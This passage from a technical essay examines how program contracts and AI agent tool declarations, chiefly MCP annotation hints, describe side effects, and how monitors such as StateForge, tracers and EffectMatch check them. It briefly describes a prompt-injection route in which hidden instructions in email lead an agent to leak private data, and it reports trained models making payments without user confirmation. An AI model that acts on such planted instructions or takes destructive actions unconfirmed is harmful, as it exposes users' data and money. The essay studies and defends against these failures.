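- Assigning to something in region r has the effect write(r).
- Running C₁ and then C₂ has the effects of both.
- "If B then C₁ else C₂" has the effects of B, C₁ and C₂.
- A procedure's type includes the effects of its body, so a call adds those effects without anyone re-examining the body.

An example in Frama-C's manual shows what the rule for "if" does. The procedure f takes a number n and two pointers, p and q. If n is positive, f writes n to the location p points to, and otherwise to the location q points to. Suppose these locations are in two regions, P and Q.

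1. The branch for positive n has the effect write(P).
2. The other branch has the effect write(Q).
3. The "if" has both, so the computed write set is {P, Q}.
4. A run with n = 4 writes only to P, and a run with n = −2 writes only to Q.

Each run writes to one region, but the computed answer contains two because both are needed to cover every run. The answer is therefore larger than the write set of any single run.

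The computed answer can also include writes that never happen. If the test were "n² is at least 0", the second branch would never run, but the rule would still count write(Q). A cleverer analysis could deal with this test, but none can deal with every test. Take any program and put a write after it. The write happens only if the program finishes, and Turing proved that no general method can decide that. So an automatic analysis that always gives an answer and never omits a possible write must sometimes include impossible ones. If Static(a) is the computed answer for action a, then for every starting state s:

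W(a, s) ⊆ ⋃ₜ W(a, t) ⊆ Static(a)

The union in the middle is over all starting states t. Such an analysis *over-approximates*.

For a reviewer, listing too many possible effects is usually better than missing some. If the developer rewrote `mark_invoice_paid` to save bank details only when a clerk had entered new ones, a log of the run on invoice 17 would omit the bank details, but the computed effects would still include them because the branch is in the code.

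The size of the over-approximation depends partly on what is known when it is computed. In Kovalenko and Redchych's system, which gives agents' tools similar declarations, a tool that updates one calendar event has a footprint naming that event. If the event's number isn't known yet, the footprint covers all events. People also over-approximate when they write specifications by hand. Dafny's manual describes a function that adds up f(i) for i from one number to another. The specification lets the function read anything that f might read for any i, including those outside the range, because this is easier to write than the exact set and often good enough.

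Frama-C lets developers recover some precision by splitting a contract into named cases. The contract for f has one case for positive n, which lists only p's location, and one for other n, which lists only q's. Anyone who knows whether n is positive then knows exactly which location f may modify. The developer of the invoice tool could likewise write one case for calls that bring new bank details and another for calls that don't.

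### Checking the clause while the program runs

Some checkers can miss forbidden writes. *CHASE* (2003) describes a quick method that compares `assignable` clauses with the program text. It finds the most common mistakes, but because it ignores aliases, it can miss a write made through a second name.

Another option is to turn the clause into an executable assertion, a test that runs with the program. Yoonsik Cheon has worked on this approach, and SpEx-JML's *JML Coverage* explains one implementation. When a procedure starts, the tool builds the set of all memory locations that the clause permits. It then intercepts each assignment and checks whether the assigned location is in the set. Aliases cause no difficulty because the tool has the actual location and doesn't need to reason about names.

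This test intercepts assignments, so it enforces the write reading. An assertion that saved the old values and compared them at the end would enforce the value reading, and would pass the alerts. Both checks cover only runs that take place. If the rewritten invoice tool's clause omitted bank details, neither check would detect the omission until a clerk entered new ones.

### What the declarations cost

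A broad clause is easy to write and never needs updating, but it permits too much. With `assignable \everything`, a procedure can't violate its clause, and callers can prove almost nothing about the state after the call. Even moderately broad clauses need extra postconditions. In one of Dafny's examples, a procedure changes only one of an object's six fields. If the clause permits changes to the whole object, the postcondition has to state that the other five fields are unchanged. Naming the single field in the clause is shorter. Dafny has no such notation for single array elements, so the developer has to permit changes to the whole array and state separately which elements stay the same.

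Narrow clauses break when the code changes. Grahl and colleagues point out that a contract listing the exact locations behind a list of numbers has to reveal how the program stores the list. If the developer replaces linked nodes with an array, the contract becomes wrong even though the list behaves as before. A procedure's clause must also cover the clauses of everything the procedure calls, so one new write in a widely used helper can force changes in dozens of contracts.

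Dynamic frames avoid most of this by naming the set of locations. But the name doesn't show which locations the set contains, which a reviewer may want to know. If a vendor's footprint includes both its notifications and its bank details, `modifies vendor.Repr` permits writing to both, but the contract would look the same if the footprint contained only notifications.

A broken clause matters more for some items than for others. Updating twenty contracts because a developer added a field that stores the last value for undo is a nuisance, but if a helper starts writing to vendors' bank details, the company should want all twenty proofs to fail. A sensible compromise is to group routine items, such as caches and undo fields, under one name and list sensitive items individually, so that any new write to a sensitive item shows up in every caller's contract.

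These clauses also cover only the code and contracts that the verifier reads. The trigger runs in the database, outside the Java program. Unless the contract of the routine that sends the update mentions the trigger, the proof can succeed even if the list omits the notification.

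## What AI agents' tools declare about their effects

An `assignable` clause names the items a procedure may write to, and a verifier rejects code that breaks it. Many tools for AI agents declare much less about their effects. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer can describe a tool's effects with four yes-or-no hints. These hints don't identify which items the tool may change, and the protocol includes no check that they are accurate.

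### The four hints

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common interface between AI applications and outside software. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to a release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the protocol's three parts. The *host* is the AI application, such as a chat program. A *server* is a separate program, on the same machine or elsewhere, that offers tools. A *client* inside the host handles the connection to one server. The accounts department would need a server that offers `mark_invoice_paid`.

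When a client asks a server what tools it has, the server returns a definition of each. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, a definition contains a name and a schema for the tool's arguments. It may also contain a description, a schema for the result, and *annotations*, which include the hints. The table paraphrases the hints' wording in the schema for the latest revision, *v2026_07_28*, and adds accurate values for the invoice tool.

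| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Invoice tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds things | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | false |

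The hints about destruction and repetition apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

The invoice tool overwrites the status, so it does more than add data. It acts only within the company's own database, so its domain of interaction is closed. It is harder to judge whether repeating a call has any further effect. A second call leaves the status at "paid", but the trigger runs again and will add a second notification unless its author made it check for an existing one. A developer who didn't know about the trigger would probably set `idempotentHint` to true in good faith.

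A tool that deleted the oldest vendor record each time it was called would have the same four hint values as `mark_invoice_paid`. A reviewer can therefore learn from the hints that a tool writes to something, but not whether it writes to bank details.

The word "modify" is as ambiguous in the schema as it was in program verification. The schema doesn't make clear whether a tool counts as read-only if it only overwrites a vendor's bank details with identical ones.

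Idempotence has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent sets a vendor's account to 7731 and the acknowledgement gets lost. Before the agent tries again, a colleague corrects the number to 8804. The second call changes it back to 7731, erasing the correction. The tool is still idempotent by the schema's definition, because two calls in a row leave the same state as one. A March 2026 blog post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client can conclude from the idempotence hint, but that holds only if nobody else writes to the same items in the meantime.

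Trofimov and Novikov add that the hint supplies no *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Such keys seem to help a lot. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which the keys reduced the rate of repeated writes by agents from 28% to 4%.

The hints date from March 2025. The July 2026 revision changed much of the protocol, including how clients and servers keep track of a conversation, but the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints. In March 2026 five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI staff on trust and sensitive data. An interest group is reviewing such proposals and considering whether a server should attach annotations to a tool's results as well as to its definition.

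### What silence means

In STRIPS, the 1971 planning system, anything an action's effect lists leave out stays as it was. An action with empty lists therefore changes nothing, and a planner can safely insert it anywhere. Under MCP, by contrast, a tool with no hints counts as one that may modify or destroy things, do more damage if the agent calls it twice, and reach the outside world.

Each default suits its purpose. A planner has to predict the state after ten or twenty actions, which it couldn't do if every unlisted fact might be false after the first. OpenJML's cautious default for procedures without a clause creates the same difficulty. An MCP client usually only has to decide whether to ask the user before a call. The user may lose data if the client wrongly assumes the call is safe, but only has to click once more if it wrongly assumes danger.

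The two conventions also apply to different things. A STRIPS author who lists only an invoice's status as an effect has also claimed that the action leaves bank details unchanged. A developer who sets both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` to false has claimed only that the tool adds something somewhere. These hints don't list the items a tool affects, so nothing can be inferred from the fact that bank details aren't mentioned.

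MCP's hints default to their highest-risk values, so if a client applies these defaults, setting a hint can only make a tool look safer. Users may have to confirm some extra actions when an honest developer sets no hints, but a dishonest developer gains nothing without setting one. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the schema states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

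During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it knows it can't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers acknowledge that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to get it from network controls or a sandbox.

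Many servers set no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. A client that takes a missing hint to mean a tool is safe is in effect applying the STRIPS convention, which assumes that an action changes only what its description lists, even though nobody has promised that the list is complete. Most clients also assume that users trust any server they install, so they treat a company's own server the same as a stranger's. Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. The closest thing to a filter based on the hints is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users switch on.

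None of the hints describes which data a tool reads, although reading can be dangerous in combination with other abilities. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, sees text from untrusted sources, and can send messages out. An attacker can then hide instructions in an email or calendar event to get the agent to send them the private data. A tool that searches a mailbox can be correctly labeled read-only and still supply the first two. The maintainers say the risk belongs to the session and not to any single server, so a label on one tool can't describe it.

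### Safe methods on the web

The web has relied on an unenforced declaration of this kind for decades. Every request under HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, names a method. The HTTP standard classifies some methods as *safe*, meaning that a client using them neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, while POST and DELETE are not. Search engines depend on this distinction when they follow millions of links without asking permission.

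Nothing in HTTP stops a developer from writing a page that deletes a record when it receives a GET request. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the links on a page before the user clicked them. Some web applications had ordinary links labelled "delete", which had worked well enough while only people, who read the labels, clicked them. The accelerator followed those links too and deleted users' data.

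The HTTP standard defines a "safe" request by what the client asks for, so a safe request can still cause the server to write data. A GET request usually adds a line to an access log, and one that comes from clicking an advertisement may charge the advertiser. This definition is a sensible way to assign blame, but it makes "safe" a poor guide to a request's write set.

HTTP's declaration is formally stronger than MCP's, since a server that deletes records on GET violates the standard, while under the MCP schema, hints may be inaccurate. Site owners probably also have more incentive to comply, because misusing GET damages their own data as soon as a search engine visits. A tool with a false read-only hint usually damages the data of whoever installed it, and its developer may never hear about it.

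### What servers declare in 2026

Trofimov and Novikov measured how developers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, a public catalogue that listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 that had no remote address, because testing those would have meant running strangers' code. They requested the tool list from each of the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Nearly all the rest failed to connect. For each of the 98,291 tools returned, they recorded whether each hint was set to true, set to false or missing.

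Of the tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. These shares are high partly because a single publisher supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), every one of which had all four hints. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

The most common combination of hints was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It appeared on 39.9% of all tools, but the large publisher used it as a template, and without that publisher's tools the share was only 7.3%. Widespread use of the hints therefore isn't good evidence that developers thought about each tool.

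Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless under the schema. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied, and only 3.1% were marked as destructive. Without the large publisher, these figures are 11.7% and 3.2%. The 26.0% of tools with no hints count as potentially destructive by default. A client that follows the defaults would therefore warn about at least nine times as many tools as developers have marked as destructive, and users who see that many warnings may stop reading them.

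A smaller survey found that hints were rarer. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that are published as npm packages, a common format for JavaScript software, and run on users' own machines. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 195 worked, 150 failed to start or respond properly, 53 needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints.

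| | Servers that returned an answer | Tools | Tools with no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all tools | 4,838 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar | 195 | 2,766 | 58.8% |

The large publisher accounts for most of the difference between 26.0% and 58.8%. The surveys also covered different populations. Trofimov and Novikov contacted remote servers, while Afsar ran servers locally, so Afsar's sample could include servers available only as local packages, but the census could not. Companies that host a server for others may well take more care over its definitions, though neither survey tested this.

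Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. In Afsar's sample, each server with tools had hints on all of them (72 servers) or on none (122), so the sample is closer to 194 independent observations than to 2,766, the number of tools. One server had 300 tools, almost 11% of the total, so its developer alone could have moved the result by nearly 11 points, about the gap between 47.2% and 58.8%.

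Sampling well-known servers makes missing hints look less common. When Afsar applied the same method to 24 reference and popular servers, 41.5% of the tools lacked hints.

Neither survey shows whether the hints are true. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, and Afsar called none with side effects. A tool marked read-only might write to a database, and a tool with no hints might be harmless. Trofimov and Novikov note that a tool may also be safer than its hints suggest, for example because its code discards duplicate requests, and that measuring the difference between hints and behavior would require analyzing the implementations.

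Bug reports from the code repositories of MCP servers provide a little evidence about wrong hints, but they can't show how common wrong hints are, because a wrong hint is reported only if somebody notices it. Taraghi and colleagues narrowed 13,555 repositories containing MCP servers to 279, identified 407 bug reports in them that related to MCP, and sorted these into types of fault.

Tools that share copied code can also have different descriptions. Afsar found no pair of tools from different servers with nearly identical descriptions, although an earlier study by Kim and colleagues had found widespread copying of code between MCP repositories. Afsar tested whether the findings differed because copied servers fail to start more often and found no sign of this, but couldn't rule out that developers copy the code and rewrite the description. If they do, an agent could see quite different descriptions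 for two tools with the same footprint.

### Declarations with footprints

Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated environment for agents, to see what richer declarations would make possible. Its main part is an office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Every tool has one of four effect types, and each type comes with a rule for the agent.

| Effect | What the tool does | Example | Rule |
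|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes a result from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | don't call it for a value already known |
| Read | looks at the state without changing it | find events | don't repeat it unless something has been written since |
| Write | makes a change that someone can correct later | move an event | read the state first |
| Destructive | does something nobody can take back | delete an event, send an email | propose it and wait for confirmation |

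The last two differ in their consequences. The tool that sends email counts as destructive because its effect can't be undone once recipients have read the message. Under MCP, the same tool could truthfully have `destructiveHint` set to false, because it only adds a message to the mailbox. A client that asked for confirmation only when that hint was true would send the email without asking.

Each tool also has a flag for idempotence, which is independent of its effect type. Cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, because cancelling it again changes nothing. Adding an item to a shopping cart is an ordinary write but not idempotent.

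MCP entirely lacks the third part, the footprint. A footprint consists of patterns for what a tool reads and writes, with placeholders for the arguments. `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, so a call with the argument 12 has the footprint `event:12`. `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning all events. If the footprints of two calls don't overlap, the calls can run in either order.

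For `mark_invoice_paid`, the write patterns might be `invoice:{id}`, `notification:*`, `setting:alerts` and `vendor_bank:*`. The last pattern has to cover every vendor because the call's only argument is an invoice number, and the invoice's vendor is recorded in the database. The declaration covers more than any single run would change, but it includes the words "vendor bank", which the reviewer needed to see. A company that runs both the server and the client could already send such patterns in MCP's `_meta` field, which accepts custom entries, but other people's clients would ignore them.

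Kovalenko and Redchych use the declarations to define when a *trace*, the sequence of calls an agent made, is *effect-safe*:

1. Every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed.
2. The agent never repeats a write that isn't idempotent.
3. Before every write, the agent has read the state that the write changes.

A program can check all three by replaying the calls against the declarations, without a person or another model judging them. The third condition catches an agent that edits event 12 without first looking it up. It doesn't prevent lost updates, because a colleague can still change the event between the agent's read and its write.

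An effect-safe trace can also be wrong. In one version of the experiment, a model had to delete one of two events with the same title and chose the wrong one in 12 of 29 tasks. Across all 775 tasks in that test, there were only about two violations of the three conditions, so nearly all of the wrong deletions must have met them. EffectWorld therefore also fails a task if anything outside the goal has changed by the end. This check compares values, so overwriting an unrelated record with the same values would pass.

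### Whether models learn the rules

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on correct solutions to office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. The system prompt contained the written rules, including the one about confirming irreversible actions. The model received each tool's name, description and arguments, but not its declared effects.

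On new tasks of the same types, the model's success rate rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, and afterwards such violations almost disappeared. On a harder test with unfamiliar types of task and distracting extra tools, its success rate rose from 52% to 82%, and violations fell from 0.15 per task to 0.004.

The next test used an online shop with 547 tasks and 17 tools that were not in the training data. The success rate still rose after training, from 74% to 83%, but the number of calls that made payments, cancellations or refunds without confirmation also rose, from 7 to 24. When the task was to buy something, trained versions of the model paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. In three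 other small models, unconfirmed calls rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39 after training.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this in another version by adding labels for each tool's effect type and idempotence to its description, where the model could see them. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples so that the model couldn't rely on names.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
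|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Main training | 82.6% | 24 |
| Main training, with labels and some renamed tools | 83.9% | 19 |
| Main training, with examples of declining when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
| Further training to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67.1% | 5 |

With the labels, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which is not a significant difference, and remained well above the untrained model's 7. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but this version changed both the descriptions and the names, so the rise may not be due to the labels. The only trained version in the table that was more careful than the original also completed fewer tasks.

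These are small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of a label. The models were also given only the effect types and idempotence flags, not the footprints. Still, the results are a reason not to depend on the model to act on a declaration. The host can read the label too, and can ask the user before every destructive call even if the model doesn't. MCP's maintainers similarly recommend that developers keep safety guarantees in deterministic controls. A host that does this still depends on the label being accurate.

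## Checking an action's effects against its declaration

Trofimov and Novikov called no tools in their census, so they couldn't tell which hints were true. Checking a hint requires running the tool, or watching it run, and comparing what it does with what its developer declared.

### What a test run can prove

Suppose a tester runs a tool on a copy of the company's database that nobody else is using, and takes snapshots before and after. If an item has changed, the tool wrote to it, directly or through a trigger, so a single run is enough to refute any declaration that omits the item. If an item is the same in both snapshots, the tool may have left it alone, written the value it already had, or changed it and put it back.

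More runs can help. Suppose a tool always sets payment alerts to "on", and alerts are already on in 90% of the starting states. Each run misses the write with probability 0.9, so n independent runs all miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ. With 20 runs, that probability is 0.12, and the tester needs 44 runs to bring it below 0.01. If alerts are already on in 99% of starting states, 20 runs all miss the write with probability 0.82, and the tester needs 459 runs to get below 0.01.

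These figures are optimistic because real starting states are rarely independent. If alerts have been on all year, every copy of this year's live data starts with alerts on, so using a thousand copies is no better than using one.

Choosing the starting states takes far fewer runs. For items with only two values, such as alerts, two runs are enough to find every unconditional write of a fixed value. The tester starts one run from any state and the other with each of these items set to its opposite value. In one of the two runs, the item starts with the value the tool doesn't write, so the write changes it. This doesn't find writes that depend on a condition the tester hasn't thought of, such as an invoice being overdue, and the database's rules may forbid the opposite state.

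Neither method finds the redundant write to the vendor's bank details in `mark_invoice_paid`, however many runs the tester pays for.

### Learning an action's effects from examples

Planning researchers meet the same ambiguity when they try to learn an action's effects from recorded examples instead of writing them by hand. If the records contain the full state before and after each action, the usual method is to list the facts that changed. *Learning Strips Action Models with Classical Planning* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018) calls this straightforward. But the list will omit any effect that was already true before the action in every example.

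Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, therefore work with two bounds. Let eff(a) be the true effects of action a, and let each observed run of a lead from a state s to a state s′. Then:

⋃ (s′ − s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The union and the intersection range over all observed runs of a. The left side contains every fact that became true in at least one run, and these must be effects. The right side contains every fact that was true after every run. Only these can be effects, because an action's effects are always true after it runs.

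For invoice 17, one run gives these bounds:

- The lower bound is {paid, notification exists}.
- The upper bound is {paid, notification exists, account is 4402, alerts are on}.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) proves that a list fits a single run exactly when it lies between the two bounds. Two facts are undecided here, so four lists fit. With a thousand unchanged items, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would.

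Now suppose the tester resets the invoice, removes the notification, switches alerts off, sets the vendor's account to 7731, and runs the tool again. Alerts end up on, so the tester adds "alerts are on" to the lower bound. The account is still 7731, so the tester removes "account is 4402" from the upper bound. Both bounds are now {paid, notification exists, alerts are on}, so the tester has identified the effects exactly with two well-chosen runs.

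The bank details are not among them, although the code wrote to the bank details both times. In this kind of model, an effect sets an item to a fixed value. The model can't express "writes back whatever was there", so the learner couldn't learn that effect from any number of examples.

Before the bounds meet, a planner has to act without knowing all the effects. Stern and Juba list only the proven effects and treat every fact that was true before every observed run as a precondition. After the first run, their planner would use the invoice tool only if the vendor's account is 4402 and alerts are on. In those states, it doesn't matter whether the tool also sets alerts to "on". They prove that plans made this way never fail, but the planner rejects many plans that would have worked. In their delivery example, it at first lets a truck drive from A to B only if the package is where it was in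 the recorded trip.

A reviewer could apply the same idea by approving a tool only for starting states that resemble the tested ones. A company that had tested `mark_invoice_paid` only with alerts on would then not let an agent call it when a manager had switched alerts off.

Stern and Juba also calculate how many recorded plans are enough for the cautious model to be useful:

m ≥ (2 ln d)·|A|/ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

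Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of items, and d the largest number of values an item can have. With probability 1 − δ, the planner will then fail to find a plan for at most a fraction ε of new solvable problems of the same kind. For 50 tools, 200 yes-or-no facts, and ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 292,000 recorded plans.

That number falls sharply if the learner can generalize from one example of an action to all similar cases, e.g. from driving one truck to driving any truck. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) proves a bound for this setting that doesn't depend on the number of trucks or places. For a small delivery problem with three kinds of action, the bound is 324 recorded plans at the same 5% levels. In experiments on twelve standard planning problems, at most two recorded plans were enough to recover the true model, so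 the bounds are very cautious.

These sample sizes concern how often the planner finds a plan. The guarantee that its plans work holds for any number of examples, but Juba and colleagues assume that the learner sees the complete state, that each action has a definite outcome, and that no effect depends on a condition. A trigger that writes to an unrecorded table violates the first assumption, and a tool that emails a reminder only for overdue invoices violates the last.

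An unchanged state can also mean that the action never took place. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), Jonas Reiter, Gebler and Geffner train a neural network to learn actions from examples. In their model, an action with unmet preconditions changes nothing, so an unchanged state could mean either that the preconditions were unmet or that the effects were already true. Some business tools create a similar ambiguity by returning normally after declining a request. If a permission check stopped the tool each time, twenty runs without changes show very little about its effects.

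### StateForge's tests of reads and writes

*StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) runs tests of this kind on a large scale. It generates 544 simulated applications in which agents can practise, each with about 51 tools. Every tool has a declaration of whether it reads or writes, which parts of the state it may affect, and when it should fail.

A program runs sequences of tool calls and records the state before and after each one. A tool declared as a read fails if it changed anything, and one declared as a write fails if it changed anything outside its declared scope, which can include knock-on updates. If repairs don't fix the failures, Fei and colleagues discard the application. They claim only that the surviving tools are consistent with their declarations "on the tested interactions".

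They have an advantage that most companies lack. Each application is a single Python program that keeps all its data in known places, with none in an outside email service or a forgotten table, so a snapshot can include everything.

But the checks compare only net changes. In one of the tasks, the agent has to remove Wi-Fi from a hotel's list of amenities and then put it back. The list should be the same at the start and the end, so comparing the two doesn't reveal whether the agent did both steps or skipped them. Fei and colleagues plan to add constraints on intermediate behaviour in future work.

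The rules for comparing values can hide changes too. StateForge ignores the order of items in a list, which is sensible for a list of amenities. But if an application contacts a list of approvers from top to bottom, a tool could swap the first two and StateForge would not detect the change. Fei and colleagues note that developers have to store the order explicitly if it matters.

They also turn the comparison into a score for training agents. If a task requires N changes, the agent gets M of them right, and unrequested changes have a total weight of U, the score is M/(N + U). For example, an agent that makes one of two required changes and adds an unrelated record with two fields scores 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25. Training with this score, after training on recorded examples, raised a small model's average success on a customer-service benchmark from 85.3% to 91.2%. They didn't test how much of that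 gain came from penalising unrequested changes.

### What each instrument can miss

The table applies four ways of observing a call to invoice 17.

| Instrument | What it shows for invoice 17 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back the invoice | the new status | every other item |
| Snapshots of all tables | the new status and the notification | redundant writes, restored values, anything outside the database |
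| A log of every write | all five writes | tables without logging, anything outside the database, code that didn't run this time |
| System-call tracing | the database server writing to its files | which rows it wrote, and any channel the tracer doesn't cover |

A *system call* is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over the network. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tracer for AI agents that uses eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the core of an operating system. It records an agent's system calls and intercepts its encrypted messages, so an investigator can match the actions requested in the model's output with those the machine performed. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a tracer that follows data from the process that writes a file to one that later reads it.

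Tracing works well for agents that edit files and run commands, but less well for `mark_invoice_paid`, because its writes to the status and the bank details both appear as a database server writing to its own files. If the server is on another machine, the tracer records only a network message. Agent-Warden's prototype also leaves out several channels, including pipes, sockets and memory-mapped files, which a program can change by writing to memory, without a system call for each write.

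However it is monitored, a run can show that a tool does something its declaration rules out, but it can't show that the tool never does something its declaration says it might. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) compares declared and observed network use in repositories of MCP tools. In 5 repositories, both the declarations and the runs indicated that tools send data out. In another 14, only the declarations did. The paper rightly doesn't count those 14 as errors, because the code might send data only with particular arguments or a valid password. It also describes a tool that did more than its incomplete description suggested.

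Checkers can be faulty too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) tests the tools in four agent benchmarks by checking the whole state after a call against a written contract. Two of the violations this check reported were false alarms. It treated 2 and 2.0 as equal, so it would miss a change from one to the other. Gaps in its handling of list arguments left three tools untestable. In one trial, a deliberately broken tool crashed, and the checker recorded no violation.

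### Confirming only what the agent asked for

Reading back the requested item is the weakest instrument in the table, but it is useful when a reply gets lost. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a wrapper between the agent and its tools. When a call times out or returns an unclear result, the wrapper checks a condition that describes the requested change and gets one of three answers:

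- **True:** the change is there, so the wrapper doesn't repeat the call.
- **False:** the change isn't there, so the wrapper repeats the call with the same idempotency key.
- **Unknown:** the evidence is inconclusive, perhaps because the update isn't visible yet, so the wrapper waits and checks again.

In one task, the agent has to record an invoice, and the condition is that a row exists with the right invoice number and amount. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn against checking only that the row exists, because that would accept a half-finished write. But even the full condition covers only that row, so it would still be true if the call had also replaced a vendor's bank details.

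Their own results show how much such a condition can miss. They ran the invoice task 25 times in a simulator that often injected timeouts and other faults, using an agent that simply retried after errors. The agent met the task's conditions in 96% of runs, but 76% of runs had duplicate side effects, so at least 72% passed the goal check despite having duplicates.

With the wrapper, duplicates fell to 20% and success rose to 100%. In a task that involved activating a customer's account, duplicates fell from 72% to 20%. The experiment used one small model, two tasks and hand-written conditions, but it is good evidence that agents should check before they retry.

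### How EffectMatch compares approval with outcome

EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, compares everything that changed with everything somebody approved. It needs two lists in the same format:

- **A, the approved outcome**, contains the lasting changes that the approver accepts for this one execution. For invoice 4711, A has a single entry, the status changing from pending to paid.
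- **E, the observed outcome**, contains the lasting changes that the system traces to this execution. If a trigger also adds a notification, E has two entries.

Both are multisets, i.e. they keep count of repeated entries, so sending one email and sending two are different outcomes. EffectMatch then gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete, and E = A |
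| Diverged | E is complete, and E ≠ A |
| Indeterminate | the system can't establish that E is complete |

EffectMatch's "indeterminate" differs from the "unknown" in Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper. The wrapper returns "unknown" when it can't determine whether the requested change happened. EffectMatch can return "indeterminate" even when it has confirmed the requested change, because something it didn't observe may also have changed.

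Completeness applies only within a boundary, which the people who set up the system define in advance by registering tables, triggers and permitted operations. Before each run, EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the agent's database account could make a lasting change or send something out. If it finds a route it can't classify, such as an unregistered function or a link to another database, it refuses to run the action.

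With PostgreSQL, a protected call then goes through these steps:

1. EffectMatch checks that the approval still fits the current state, and marks it as used.
2. It certifies the boundary.
3. It locks the registered tables, reads them, and runs the command in a transaction that it keeps open.
4. It makes the database run any postponed triggers immediately, so that their writes are included.
5. It builds E from the recorded writes, or from the net changes cross-checked against those writes, and compares E with A.
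6. If the two match, it checks the boundary and the transaction again and commits. Otherwise it rolls everything back.
7. It saves the decision, so that later steps can't continue from a result it rejected.

The operator chooses whether to compare individual writes or net changes, and how much detail to compare. The coarsest option in the paper is to count the writes to each table. The counts would reveal an extra notification, but they would be the same for two imports of 200 customers that differ in one customer's name. Comparing values would reveal that difference.

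Comparing only net changes is easier to defend here than in an ordinary test, because each approval covers a single run. The locks keep a colleague from saving a new account number during the call, and because the transaction stays open, no other program reads alerts as "off". If the agent had read the old account number before the call began, saving it over a colleague's correction would be a net change, and the verdict would be "diverged". Someone deciding whether to let an agent use the tool in general lacks these protections and still needs the record of writes.

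### What it caught, and at what cost

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch mainly by planting faults in tasks from public benchmarks. For three database tasks, they wrote A by hand from the request and the starting data. They then added triggers that made an extra write, removed a required row or altered a value, without changing the agent's command. They ran each combination of task and fault three times, which produced 27 wrong results.

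AgentSpec, a system that applies rules to an agent's calls, was tested for comparison with a rule about which tables a command may write to. The rule blocked all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command itself. EffectMatch rejected all 27 results that the triggers had spoiled, but AgentSpec let them through because nothing in the command had changed.

Another test used twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. Here the faults were a missing write, a repeated write, an altered value and a change to an unrelated field, which together produced 117 wrong results. EffectMatch rejected all of them, while a simpler safeguard, which discards the work if any tool reports an error, accepted them all.

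In 36 runs, the researchers made the agent's software perform a write twice. EffectMatch rejected the nine runs that ended in the wrong state and accepted the 27 that ended exactly as approved. The simpler safeguard accepted all nine wrong results and discarded 12 of the 27 correct ones.

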